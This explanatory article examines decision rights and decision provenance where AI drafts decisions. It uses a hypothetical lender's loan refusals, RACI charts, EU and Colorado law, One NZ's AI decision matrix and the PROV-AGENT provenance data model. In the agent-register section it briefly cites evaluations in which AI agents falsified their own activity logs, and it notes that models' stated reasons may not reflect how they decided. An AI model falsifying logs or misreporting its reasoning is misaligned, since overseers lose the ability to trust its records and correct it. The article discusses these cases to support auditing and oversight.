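# Mapping decision rights and decision provenance in organizations that use AI

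## Who signs and who decides

A decision right is the recognized power to make a given kind of decision for an organization, such as granting a loan, hiring a clerk or closing a branch. Laws, policies and organization charts divide these rights among offices and people. Decision provenance is the record of the inputs, steps, people and systems that shaped a particular decision. Someone who maps both can compare who should decide with the person or system that actually does. Economists have studied this gap for decades, because superiors have always signed papers that subordinates wrote. AI systems now write many of the papers that subordinates used to write.

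According to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), banks let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. The Canadian-American bank TD uses an AI agent, meaning an AI system that acts in other systems as well as producing text or scores. The agent gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications, Crosman reported in *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (2026).

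### A refused loan

Suppose a customer applies to a lender for a personal loan of $20,000. An AI system checks the stated income against bank statements, scores the application, drafts a refusal with a paragraph of reasons and puts the file in a credit officer's queue. The officer opens the file and clicks "approve", which sends the refusal letter to the customer. Under the lender's credit policy, a credit officer decides on all personal loans, and the lender has not changed that rule since it introduced the AI system.

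The lender's software keeps an event log, which is a table of time-stamped steps, each tied to a case, an activity and whoever or whatever performed it. For this customer it might look like this:

| Time | Case | Activity | Performed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | 1107 | Receive application | Web form |
| 09:03 | 1107 | Check income against statements | AI system |
| 09:03 | 1107 | Score application | AI system |
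| 09:04 | 1107 | Draft refusal | AI system |
| 09:04 | 1107 | Place in officer's queue | AI system |
| 14:31 | 1107 | Open file | Credit officer |
| 14:32 | 1107 | Approve refusal | Credit officer |
| 14:32 | 1107 | Send letter | AI system |

The approval chain is the ordered series of reviews and sign-offs that a decision passes through before it takes effect. Here the chain has one step, the officer's sign-off. The officer is therefore the approver, the person whose sign-off gives the decision effect. The decision is AI-originated because an AI system first produced its proposed content, and the officer's click does not change that. It is also consequential, meaning it has a material effect on a person's rights, money, health or safety, or on the organization itself.

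The log is only part of the provenance. A full record would also cover which statements the AI system read, which versions of the model and credit policy applied, and what the officer looked at between 14:31 and 14:32. The eight rows above don't show whether that one-minute review was careless, because they would be the same whether the officer had known the customer for years or had clicked through forty files in a row.

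### The four steps of a decision

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, the financial economists Fama and Jensen (1983) divide the decision process into four steps. Initiation is generating proposals, ratification is choosing which ones to carry out, implementation is carrying them out, and monitoring is measuring and rewarding the performance of the people who decide. Because the same people usually initiate and implement, Fama and Jensen group those two steps as "decision management". They group ratification and monitoring as "decision control".

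"Separation of Ownership and Control" (Fama and Jensen, 1983) tries to explain how large organizations survive when the people who run them bear little of the gain or loss from their own decisions. It argues that these organizations separate management from control, so that no one person has exclusive power over both for the same decision. Accountants follow the same rule when they advise that whoever sends out the bills should not also record the payments. A small firm can do without the separation if its owner knows everything relevant and bears the loss from every mistake. In a large firm, the knowledge is spread among many people and is hard to pass on, so it makes sense for those who have it to propose decisions and for others to ratify them.

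At the hypothetical lender, a junior analyst used to write the recommendation and the officer ratified it. The AI system now drafts the recommendation (initiation) and sends the letter (implementation), while the officer still ratifies. Formally, this is the separation that Fama and Jensen describe. By their reasoning, the officer's role is even more important than before, because software bears none of the financial consequences of a bad loan or a wrongful refusal.

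Ranking and routing are harder to classify. If the AI system orders each day's hundred applications and the officer gets through forty, the order determines which proposals come up for ratification at all. If the system sends seemingly clear refusals to a one-click queue and doubtful ones to a senior colleague, it chooses the ratifier and, in effect, how closely the ratifier will look. Both therefore take over part of ratification, though they look like clerical preparation. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI, makes the general point that an actor that controls which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives come forward can shape a decision without holding final approval rights. Political scientists and economists call this agenda-setting power.

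Monitoring can also fail if the lender grades its drafting system by the share of drafts that officers approve, because every hurried approval then counts as evidence that the drafts are good. Ratification and monitoring fail together, even though the approval rate stays high.

### Formal and real authority

Whether ratifying a decision amounts to controlling it depends on what the ratifier knows. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) builds an economic model on this idea. It distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions, regardless of who has that right.

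In the model, a superior and a subordinate face several projects that look alike at the outset. At least one would be so bad for either party that neither would pick blindly. Both make an effort to find out more, and each either learns what every project is worth or learns nothing. The superior's probability of learning is *E* and the subordinate's is *e*. The subordinate then makes a proposal and the superior decides.

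A superior who knows the projects picks the one that is best for the superior, whatever the subordinate proposed. If only the subordinate knows the projects, the superior accepts the proposal, because the subordinate's favorite is on average worth something to the superior and a blind choice could be a disaster. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and in their model it is sensible. If neither knows the projects, none goes ahead.

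For the loan office, let the projects be the possible answers to one application: refuse, lend in full, lend less, ask for collateral. The officer is the superior and the AI drafter is the subordinate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the officer studies a case with probability 0.1 and the drafter is informed with probability 0.9. The drafter has real authority whenever the officer is uninformed and the drafter is informed:

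(1 − *E*) × *e* = (1 − 0.1) × 0.9 = 0.81

Out of 1,000 applications, the officer decides 100 and the drafter decides 810. The other 90 stay open because neither knows enough to decide them. The officer signs all 910 decisions.

The same arithmetic shows why a low override rate can mislead. Suppose the officer, after studying a file, would disagree with one informed draft in ten. Officer and drafter are both informed in 90 of the 1,000 cases, so the officer overrules 9 drafts. Of the 810 informed drafts that the officer did not study, 81 go through that the officer would have stopped. A manager who sees nine overrulings in a thousand files could easily conclude that the drafts are nearly flawless. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting overrulings as one way to measure real authority, but they caution that a subordinate who expects a veto may never make the proposal.

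In the model, an officer may study only one case in ten without being lazy, because checking brings less benefit when the drafter is more likely to be informed. Suppose *B* is what the officer gains from the best project, α is the share of that gain the officer can expect from the drafter's favorite project, and *e* is the drafter's chance of being informed. The benefit of a little more checking is then proportional to (1 − α*e*)*B*. An α of 1 means that their interests coincide. With α at 0.9, raising *e* from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts that benefit from 0.55*B* to 0.19*B*, a fall of about two thirds.

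Workload has the same effect. A superior with more subordinates has less attention for each, and when a decision is urgent, the superior makes only a cursory check. In the model, the superior signs without checking if the subordinate's interests are close enough to the superior's. If an AI system drafts 200 answers a day, an officer who reviews them all in an eight-hour shift has 2.4 minutes for each.

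Aghion and Tirole argue that this loss of control also has a benefit. A subordinate who expects a proposal to be accepted works harder to find a good one. They show that a well-run firm will therefore overload its managers somewhat, so that subordinates believe the managers won't interfere. The lender doesn't get this benefit, because its software needs no encouragement.

### Where an AI drafter fits the model badly

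The human subordinate in the model has private interests and may favor a project that brings perks, a better career or less work, so the proposal sometimes differs from what the superior would want. An AI system has no career to advance. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that theories of decision rights mostly predate modern AI and do not explicitly consider an AI model as one of the parties who decide. The part of the argument that rests on the officer's ignorance still holds when an AI system drafts the proposal, but the part about the drafter's motives needs to be replaced.

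One replacement is to assume that the AI system simply serves the organization, as Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) do in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. Their AI system finds the organization's best option with probability *R*, without effort, and only the human employee has private interests. They study how hard the employee works. In their simplest version, where the employee keeps the right to decide, the employee's effort equals 1 − *R*β, where β is how much the employee likes the AI system's choice compared with the employee's own favorite. If β is 0.8, effort is 0.6 when the AI system succeeds half the time and 0.28 when it succeeds nine times in ten. In the second case, giving the AI system the right to decide lowers effort further, to 0.1. Athey and colleagues call this falling "asleep at the wheel", and they find that an organization can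 sometimes do better with a less reliable AI system, because people then keep looking.

In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, gives reasons to doubt that the drafter serves the lender's interests. Most organizations rent their models from a vendor, which first tunes them toward values such as safety and honesty, a process known as alignment training. The organization can write instructions and design the workflow, and its staff can choose how to phrase their questions, but none of them can undo the tuning. Park calls this "stacked delegation", in which the lender hands judgment to a system whose limits an outside company has set. Managers stay responsible for decisions, but the vendor holds part of the control.

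Park tested whether such a system changes its choice when circumstances change, using 20 scenarios that each had two options and a change that could justify switching between them. Meta's Llama model was much less able to switch after alignment training than before it, and leading commercial models were at least as rigid. The evidence on the commercial models is indirect, since Park could not compare them with their untuned versions, and results from invented scenarios may not carry over to loan files. Rigidity can also be useful to a lender, as when a model refuses to recommend deceiving a customer, and Park accepts that safety and flexibility compete. The result still matters for the arithmetic above, because the lender may be unable to raise α by writing better prompts.

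The assumption in Aghion and Tirole's model that fits AI drafting worst is that an uninformed subordinate "prefers to confess ignorance" and recommends doing nothing. A language model can draft a complete and fluent refusal whether or not the file supports one. If the drafter always drafts, the 90 open files in the example each get a groundless draft, and an officer who has not studied them cannot tell them from the other 810. The drafter then settles 90% of cases instead of 81%, and one in ten of the drafts that the officer signs unread is groundless.

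### How the law draws the line

Courts and legislatures have faced the same gap between who signs a decision and who controls it. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes a German consumer who was refused credit because of a score from the credit agency SCHUFA. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision, but the EU's Court of Justice rejected this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). According to the National Law Review, the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A signature cannot establish who has real authority over the decision, because it does not show how strongly the lender draws on the score.

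*Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) covers "consequential decisions" about consumers in listed fields, such as lending, a narrower use of the phrase than the one above. An automated output "materially influences" such a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. The act's definition of "meaningful human review" requires a reviewer with the authority to override, the training to review, and enough information to understand the output. The reviewer must not default to the output and must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, so an officer who read only the draft would not meet the definition.

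The officer may never have to take it, because under the act a consumer can ask for such a review only after an adverse outcome, and the lender owes it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act also exempts tools that people use solely to summarize, draft or route information for human review. The invented lender's system produces a score, so it would probably fall outside the exemption. A lender that switched off the score and kept the drafted refusal could at least try to argue that its system only drafts, but the argument looks weak because a drafted refusal is in effect a recommendation. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

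### Losing control without changing a rule

In the invented lender's first year, the AI system is mediocre and the officer is careful, and each is informed about half the files. The officer settles 50% of cases, the drafter settles 25%, and the rest stay open. Two years later, the model is better and applications have doubled. The officer now settles 10% of cases, the drafter settles 81%, and 9% stay open, as in the worked example. Nobody decided to transfer lending decisions to software, and the credit policy, the organization chart and the responsibility matrix (a chart of who does, answers for, advises on and is told about each task) have not changed.

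One lender in this position may be no worse off, and its customers gain if the drafts are better than the officer's own judgment. But the lender no longer has people who know the files well enough to notice when the drafts go wrong. It will discover these errors late, because the officer was its main check.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the worry to whole societies. They argue that economies and states serve human interests fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labor and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed, but competition weakens it. A firm that insists on strict human oversight risks losing to one that cedes control to AI systems, so each firm has a reason to hand over a little more. The argument is based on incentives,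 not measurements, and a whole society is very different from one credit department. Still, it explains why some researchers want to track the share of decisions that AI makes. Signatures cannot provide that figure, because every decision on file in both of the lender's years carries a credit officer's name.

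## One New Zealand: dividing decisions between staff and AI agents

The invented lender lost control of its lending decisions without anyone choosing that. A company can instead settle in advance which decisions its AI agents may make and who is accountable for them. One New Zealand (One NZ), a telecoms company with more than fifty AI agents in operation in early 2026, has tried to do this. Sebastian, Weill and colleagues (2026) use One NZ in *Designing Decision Rights for AI* to illustrate their AI Decision Matrix, which they developed at MIT's Center for Information Systems Research from thirty interviews with executives at nine global companies.

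### The AI Decision Matrix

The matrix's two dimensions are ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is low when the data clearly determine the answer and high when several readings are reasonable. Risk is low when a mistake does little damage and is easy to reverse, and high when a mistake has a significant financial, operational or reputational impact.

Sebastian and colleagues also divide each decision into framing (defining the problem, the limits and what counts as success), acting, and learning from the outcome. Each combination of ambiguity and risk calls for a different division of this work:

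| Type | Ambiguity | Risk | What the matrix prescribes | Example at One NZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Automate: staff fix the framing in advance, AI acts and learns, and a human process owner watches for patterns | Picking customer groups for a marketing campaign |
| Consequential | Low | High | Manage: leaders set guardrails, people monitor and handle exceptions, and a human risk owner can change the AI | Letting an agent upgrade a customer's plan |
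| Exploratory | High | Low | Enable: people and AI work out the framing together, people monitor, and the users do the learning | Generating campaign ideas and content |
| Strategic | High | High | Lead: executives own the framing and the learning, and AI supports the acting | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

"Consequential" is narrower here than elsewhere in these pages, since it covers only high-risk decisions with a fairly clear answer.

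One NZ's agent for picking customer groups turns marketers' requests into database queries and has cut the time this takes by 60%. Staff still review each group before a campaign starts, although the matrix would allow more automation. In customer service, AI agents resolve more than 60% of customers' questions in the company's app. Leaders set one absolute rule for this work: never get a price wrong. The company uses that rule to decide which interactions need a person. One NZ also tests each agent on a small group before extending it.

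Decisions can move from one cell to another. One NZ's marketing teams began by using agents to write content and are now developing agents that run whole campaigns and adapt them to customers' behavior. Sebastian and colleagues classify this as a move from exploratory to strategic decisions. In the network, fifteen agents analyze data and people lead the decision, but the company has been adding closed-loop automation, in which software acts on its own findings. An outsider therefore can't tell from the label "strategic" how much people still decide.

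The matrix also groups recommending, authorizing and carrying out an action under "acting". It therefore omits Fama and Jensen's distinction between proposing and ratifying, and doesn't distinguish an AI system that drafts a refusal from one that issues it.

If the loan office wrongly refuses a $20,000 loan, the lender loses a little interest, so the refusal could count as routine when judged only by risk to the company. But it may be a serious loss for the customer. A lender that uses the matrix should count harm to customers as a separate risk.

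The briefing is weak evidence because it draws on interviews with executives, One NZ approved some of the material about itself, and nobody compared companies that used the matrix with companies that didn't. The matrix is a reasonable way to start a discussion about delegation, but the briefing doesn't establish that the resulting division of work is safe, or even that staff follow it.

### A responsibility matrix for the loan office

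A responsibility matrix, or RACI chart, assigns work to particular parties. Smith and Erwin's *Role & Responsibility Charting (RACI)* defines the four letters. The responsible party (R) does the work, and several people can share this role. The accountable person (A) ultimately answers for the decision and can approve or veto it. Consulted people (C) give input before the decision, and informed people (I) hear about it afterwards. Each row must have exactly one A, and "authority must accompany accountability".

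At the invented lender, a credit manager runs the loan office. A model owner, who is also an employee, configures and tests the AI drafter, and an outside vendor supplies the underlying model. One possible chart is:

| Decision | AI drafter | Officer | Credit manager | Model owner | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide one application | R | A | I | – | – |
| Set score thresholds for refusals and the one-click queue | – | C | A | R | – |
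| Write or change the drafter's prompt | – | C | A | R | – |
| Release a new model version | – | – | – | I | A/R |
| Put a new version into use | – | C | A | R | C |
| Check past drafts for errors and missed options | – | C | A | R | – |
| Suspend the drafter | – | I | I | A/R | I |

The credit manager has four of the seven As. In such cases, Smith and Erwin suggest asking whether someone lower down could take over a few of them. Here that would mostly mean letting the model owner approve their own proposals. The exception is suspending the drafter, which could be delegated because it is urgent and easy to reverse.

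### Can an AI agent be responsible or accountable?

An agent can hold an R in most of the published charts. *HADA* (Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta, 2025), a design for supervising AI in a bank, marks its AI system R and a business manager A for the individual loan decision. The four software developers interviewed for *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) gave the agent an R for a few tasks and shared some others with it. They thought an agent could never be accountable for a task.

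Gilmore and Nelson's *Responsibility Charting in Corrections* gives an older definition of R. It describes how Michigan's Department of Corrections used such charts after decentralizing its field services in 1976. In the paper, the R takes the initiative, develops the alternatives and perhaps makes a first recommendation, while A stands for "approve". The AI drafter fits this definition of R well, and the role is powerful because the approver chooses from what the R puts forward.

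But Gilmore and Nelson also hold the R answerable for omissions. Suppose the drafter never proposes a smaller loan to customers who could afford one. The officer sees a refusal that looks sound and has no reason to veto it. The drafter can't be held answerable for the missing option, so a person has to be. That is why the chart has a row for checking past drafts.

The A, for accountable, is even harder to assign to an AI system. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) reviews definitions of accountability from several fields and describes a process in three phases. One party gives an account of its conduct, another questions it, and the second then reaches a judgment and may impose a sanction or a remedy. An AI drafter can supply records and answer questions about them. The lender can also correct it or switch it off, but the drafter has no job, money or license to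 lose. The paper treats building software agents that take part in all three phases as a research problem, so the barrier may not be permanent. For now, if an AI system has the A for a decision, nobody who could bear the consequences is accountable for it.

Some charts contain such entries anyway. Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta mark their system both A and R for creating work tickets, and *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) does the same for software that detects deadlocks between agents. These tasks can matter more than they seem to. If customers' complaints reach the ethics manager as tickets, for example, the system that creates the tickets influences which complaints anyone considers.

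*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) is worded more carefully. It allows an organization to record an agent as an "auditable executor", but an identifiable person or institution must accept or reject the remaining risk. That role counts only if its holder can actually refuse.

### Thresholds, prompts and model updates

The lower rows of the lender's chart can matter more than the first. Suppose the drafter proposes refusal below a score of 600 and the model owner raises the threshold to 620. If 60 of every 1,000 applicants score between the two, 60 drafts change from approval to refusal at once. An officer who studies one file in ten will sign 54 of them unread. If the chart had only its first row, the officer would answer for all 60 and would be a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it.

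Prompts can set credit policy, though they are easily mistaken for a technical matter. An instruction to recommend refusal whenever the proof of income is incomplete is credit policy, no matter who writes it. The credit manager is therefore accountable (A) for prompts, and the model owner is responsible (R) for them.

In Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta's test scenario, a data scientist adds applicants' ZIP codes to the loan model because they reduce credit losses. ZIP codes also track local income, so the model may now penalize people for living in poor areas. The business manager approves the new version, but the ethics manager is only marked I (informed), and the problem surfaces when a customer complains. Marking the ethics manager C (consulted) would have given them a chance to object before the launch.

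When the update comes from the vendor, the lender's chart can assign authority that the lender doesn't have. If the vendor replaces the old version automatically, the credit manager has an A on the chart but can't veto the update. The lender needs a contract that lets it stay on the old version while it tests the new one. Even then, as Park argued, the lender can't undo the vendor's tuning.

### The agent register

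Before One NZ deploys an agent, it names a business owner who is accountable for the agent's outcomes. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles financial records, while a finance leader in the AI and data team built it and looked after it day to day. By Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, the finance leader, who knew the agent better, probably held much of the real authority.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose a more detailed register. They point out that an agent keeps running after the person who set it up has moved on, and that it stores the instruction but not the purpose behind it. Each entry in their register therefore has a named owner, a one-line purpose in the owner's words, only the permissions needed for that purpose, and an expiry date after which the agent stops unless someone renews it. A separate system logs what the agent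 does. They cite OpenAI's internal evaluations in 2026, in which agents falsified their own activity logs. Three of the four researchers disclose an interest, as they work on tools for reviewing decisions.

For the loan drafter, the purpose might be "draft answers to personal-loan applications for an officer's approval". That covers reading applications and bank statements, and placing drafts in the queue. But in the event log for the $20,000 loan, the AI system also sent the letter. The owner would have to decide whether to widen the stated purpose or withdraw the permission to send letters.

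Entries go out of date quickly. Weeks after the briefing on One NZ appeared, the company chose its chief financial officer, Nick Judd, as its next chief executive, as Lagonsin reported in *One New Zealand names Nick Judd as chief executive* (2026). Kieran Byrne was due to take over finance on August 31, according to Mitchell's *One New Zealand names CFO, CTO in executive succession* (2026). Smith and Erwin recommend charting roles instead of names, so that the chart stays accurate after such changes. Rosenbacke and colleagues want someone whom others can question about a decision afterwards. A register can satisfy both if it lists the role with the name and dates of each person who has held it.

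A register also covers only the agents that someone has entered. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey, commissioned by a vendor of control tools, in which 82% of organizations had discovered unapproved agents and only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old ones. They advise treating the figures as rough.

### Comparing the chart with practice

A chart records the authority that managers intend people to have, but staff may work quite differently. One NZ's *The Trust Imperative* (2026) makes a similar point about human oversight, arguing that it cannot exist only in policy. Its example is a chatbot that technically allows customers to reach a person but makes it difficult.

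An auditor could start with separate interviews. In Michigan, regional and central staff each filled in a chart of 35 decisions alone, so that nobody could defer to a superior. The organizers then counted the answers. For leases, ten people assigned approval to the central office, although the reorganization was supposed to move such decisions to the regions. Ten thought area managers were only consulted on leases, and five thought area managers initiated them. The group eventually agreed that area managers should propose leases and regional administrators should approve them.

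At the lender, the auditor would ask the officer, the credit manager and the model owner who can change the refusal threshold, without showing them the chart. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) similarly combines a responsibility matrix with interviews that cover who has oversight. Gilmore and Nelson also suggest having people fill in one chart for how things are and another for how they think things should be. Even the chart of how things are contains only what people believe or are willing to admit.

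Override records show more of what people actually do. The auditor would look for drafts that the officer changed, threshold changes that the credit manager rejected, and the last time anyone suspended the drafter. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact", and they consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative than the number of stops. If a record shows no rejections, the proposals may have been good or the manager may not have read them.

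Sampling cases can help tell these apart. The auditor could draw 50 applications that the officer approved with one click and have a second officer decide each one without seeing the draft. If the first officer would have stopped one in ten of the unread drafts, as in the earlier example, and the second officer judges files the same way, the sample will contain five such cases on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.9⁵⁰, or about one in 200. Real officers disagree, so the auditor should also have the second officer decide some files that the first one studied closely, and use the disagreement on those as a baseline.

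The same approach works for the lower rows of the chart. For each of the last ten prompt changes, the auditor finds out who wrote it, who approved it and when, using the event log where it covers the change. If the approvals came after the changes took effect, the credit manager did not control them. The lender can then restore the manager's veto or openly give the model owner the A.

The comparison needs repeating whenever the work changes. One NZ used AI to replace a ten-day process for activating mobile services with one that takes under ten minutes, according to Wright's *How One NZ cut provisioning time from 10 days to 10 minutes* (2026). A chart of the old process would probably assign people to steps that no longer exist.

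## PROV-AGENT: a data model for recording how a decision was produced

An auditor who wants to compare a responsibility matrix with practice needs records of individual decisions. The lender's event log lists the steps in the refusal of the $20,000 loan but doesn't connect them, so nobody could tell from it whether the letter contains the text the AI system drafted. A provenance graph records these connections. PROV-AGENT, which researchers at Oak Ridge and Argonne National Laboratories in the United States published in August 2025, is a data model for building such graphs when AI agents do part of the work.

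### Entities, activities and agents

PROV-AGENT extends PROV, a general standard for describing where things come from. The World Wide Web Consortium's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines PROV's three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a bank statement or a letter. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, for an entity or for what another agent does. A PROV agent can be a person, an organization or a piece of running software, so the term is much broader than "AI agent".

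Named relations link the three types:

| Relation | Links | Example from the loan office |
|---|---|---|
| used | Activity → entity | Scoring → bank statements |
| wasGeneratedBy | Entity → activity | Score → scoring |
| wasInformedBy | Activity → activity | Drafting → call to the language model |
| wasAssociatedWith | Activity → agent | Review → credit officer |
| wasAttributedTo | Entity → agent | Refusal text → AI drafter |
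| actedOnBehalfOf | Agent → agent | Credit officer → lender |

The names are in the past tense because PROV describes what happened. It can also record the plan an agent meant to follow, such as a version of the credit policy, so an auditor can compare the plan with what happened. The last relation in the table is delegation. Under W3C's definition, whoever delegates "retains some responsibility for the outcome of the delegated work".

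Scientists mainly used provenance to make their computations reproducible. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) proposed using it to hold organizations accountable for automated decisions. They counted both what led up to a decision and its later effects as part of its provenance. They were thinking of networks that cross company boundaries, where one faulty sensor could set off a series of automated actions and nobody could find the cause. Their paper sets out the idea and the research it would need, but they did not build a system.

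### What PROV-AGENT adds

Many AI agent frameworks log prompts and responses but keep these logs apart from the rest of the work, so an auditor can read what the model wrote but can't see what happened because of it. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) combines the logs and the record of the rest of the work in one graph. It treats the AI agent as a type of PROV agent, and each tool run or model call as an activity. Prompts, responses, the agent's decisions and the description of the model, including its provider and settings, are entities.

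The software collects this information through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools such as a database search. MCP tools have defined inputs and outputs, which makes them easy to record. When the tool server starts, the software creates an entry for the AI agent. A programmer adds one line of code above each tool, and the software then records the inputs and outputs of every run in the graph. A wrapper around the language model stores each prompt and response and links the call to the tool run that depended on it.

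Souza and colleagues demonstrated PROV-AGENT on metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge. Sensors collect data as the printer lays down each layer. A physics model predicts the results of several possible settings for the next layers, a program scores the options, and an AI agent uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick one. Each layer's choice is an input to the next, so one bad choice can spoil the rest of the part. The live link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the team ran its queries on a workflow that imitates the printing process.

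Some queries run backward, for example from a surprising choice to the prompt and response behind it, or all the way to the first sensor reading. The influence query runs forward and is recursive. It starts from the layer 2 decision, finds the tool run that used it and the decision that run generated, and repeats both steps until it reaches the last layer. It returns everything the layer 2 decision could have influenced. In a print job, that means every later layer, possibly thousands, so the query does little to narrow the search.

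The forward query would be more useful at the lender, where most cases don't feed into one another. If the model owner pasted an approved refusal into the drafter's prompt as an example, the query would find every draft that used that prompt, and no others.

*PROV-AGENT* gives no figures for how much the recording slows the work or how much storage it uses. In *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) describe how they try to limit this burden by having the software hold its records in memory and send them in batches while the main work continues. The demonstration shows that the queries can be run, but the team did not test whether they help people find errors faster.

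PROV-AGENT also requires someone to add the code before the work starts. *AgentTrails* (2026) presents an alternative that reconstructs provenance afterwards from raw logs and lines up several runs for comparison. A lender with years of unconnected logs would have to start with this approach, although no method can recover links to something nobody logged.

### The refused loan as a graph

Suppose the applicant in case 1107 scored 612, and the model owner had already raised the threshold for refusal from 600 to 620. A small graph of the case could contain these links:

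| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | used | Application, bank statements |
| Score of 612 | wasGeneratedBy | Scoring |
| Model call | used | Prompt version 7, score of 612, threshold of 620 |
| Model response | wasGeneratedBy | Model call |
| Drafting | wasInformedBy | Model call |
| Drafting | used | Model response |
| Refusal text | wasGeneratedBy | Drafting |
| Refusal text | wasAttributedTo | AI drafter |
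| AI drafter | actedOnBehalfOf | Credit officer (for drafting) |
| Review | used | Summary page with refusal text and score |
| Review | wasAssociatedWith | Credit officer |
| Approval | wasGeneratedBy | Review |
| Sending | used | Refusal text, approval |
| Sending | wasAssociatedWith | AI drafter |
| Letter | wasGeneratedBy | Sending |

To find out where the text came from, the auditor starts at the letter and follows the links back through the refusal text and the model response to the prompt, the score and the bank statements. The officer gave an approval but wrote none of the text, which confirms that the decision is AI-originated. The auditor also finds the threshold of 620. Under the old threshold, the drafter would have proposed a loan.

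The event log alone would not have shown that. Alnasir (2026) points out in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* that knowing one step followed another doesn't explain why the system took that step rather than another. When a model's output selects the next step, Alnasir says the record should include at least the model version, the inputs, the rule or threshold, and the resulting path. The same information would be useful for the system that sorts the lender's drafts into the one-click queue.

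**On whose behalf did the AI agent act?** The agent did the drafting on behalf of the credit officer, who is accountable for individual applications according to the lender's chart. A person has to enter this delegation because software can't observe it. The first version of PROV-AGENT's software stores only the agent's name and an identifier. The graph contains no delegation for sending the letter, so an auditor would notice that the drafting agent's registered purpose doesn't cover this step.

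**What did the approver see?** The officer's screen displayed a summary page with the refusal text and the score. The review is linked to that page but not to the bank statements, so the auditor has reason to doubt that it would count as meaningful under Colorado's new law, which expects reviewers to consider the primary evidence. However, the link proves only that the summary page was open, and the officer may have read the statements in another program or telephoned the customer without either being recorded.

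Singh and colleagues explain why such gaps are hard to close. Developers can build recording into each application, but it then captures only what they anticipated. They can also build it into the operating system, where it captures every flow of data between programs but produces an enormous, unfocused record. Neither approach can capture what an employee was thinking or detect that an officer photographed the file and asked a chatbot on a personal phone whether to approve it. Any count of AI-originated decisions that relies on provenance records will therefore tend to be too low.

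### What the model relied on

The graph records that scoring used the bank statements, but it doesn't establish that they affected the result. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a color but never puts it on the canvas. The painter used that paint while making the picture, but the picture doesn't derive from it. Similarly, a language model may receive ten documents and produce an output that depends on only one of them.

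Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve this. One of the example queries in *PROV-AGENT* retrieves the model's response so that a user can understand the reasoning behind a decision. The response records what the model wrote, but the model may not have reached its answer that way. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues titled "Language models don't always say what they think". If the refusal letter gives irregular income as the reason, the auditor should still check that reason.

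One way to check it is to run the case again with something removed. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, define a party's causal contribution to a harm in these terms:

κ = Pr[harm | what happened] − Pr[harm | the same events without that party's part]

The same subtraction can estimate a document's contribution. Suppose the drafter refuses the loan in 18 of 20 reruns with the March bank statement and in 6 of 20 without it. The statement's estimated contribution is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If the figure were close to zero, a letter that gave the March statement as the reason for refusal would be misleading. The lender can make this estimate only if it kept the inputs and can still run the same version of the model, which a vendor may have withdrawn.

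The method gives an awkward result for the officer. If the auditor replaces the officer's click with an automatic approval, the letter still goes out and the officer's contribution is zero, even if the officer had read every page. If the auditor removes the click without replacing it, the letter never goes out and the contribution is one. Hu and colleagues accept that κ can only be estimated, not observed directly, and they assign responsibility only for harms that a party could reasonably have foreseen, but the choice of comparison still determines the officer's share in a single case. Answering Aghion and Tirole's question of how often the officer was informed enough to choose differently requires a sample of many cases.

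### Right decision, wrong evidence

An organization may be tempted to skip all this when its AI system makes good decisions. Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, argues that a correct result isn't enough, and names three kinds of provenance that a workflow also needs:

- Decision provenance identifies the current rules and accepted facts that actually governed an action. This is narrower than what Singh and colleagues mean by the term.
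- Execution provenance ties each task to evidence of completion that someone other than the AI agent can check.
- Change provenance records which earlier work depended on a rule or fact, so that people know what to redo when it changes.

For a loan refusal, that would mean a link to the credit policy in force that day, proof that the income check took place, and a list of the refusals to reopen if the policy turned out to be wrong. Salas, a Microsoft employee who did this work independently, built a system called MATRIX that uses a language model for interpretation and fixed rules to enforce such requirements. Most of the tests used Microsoft's small model Phi-4.

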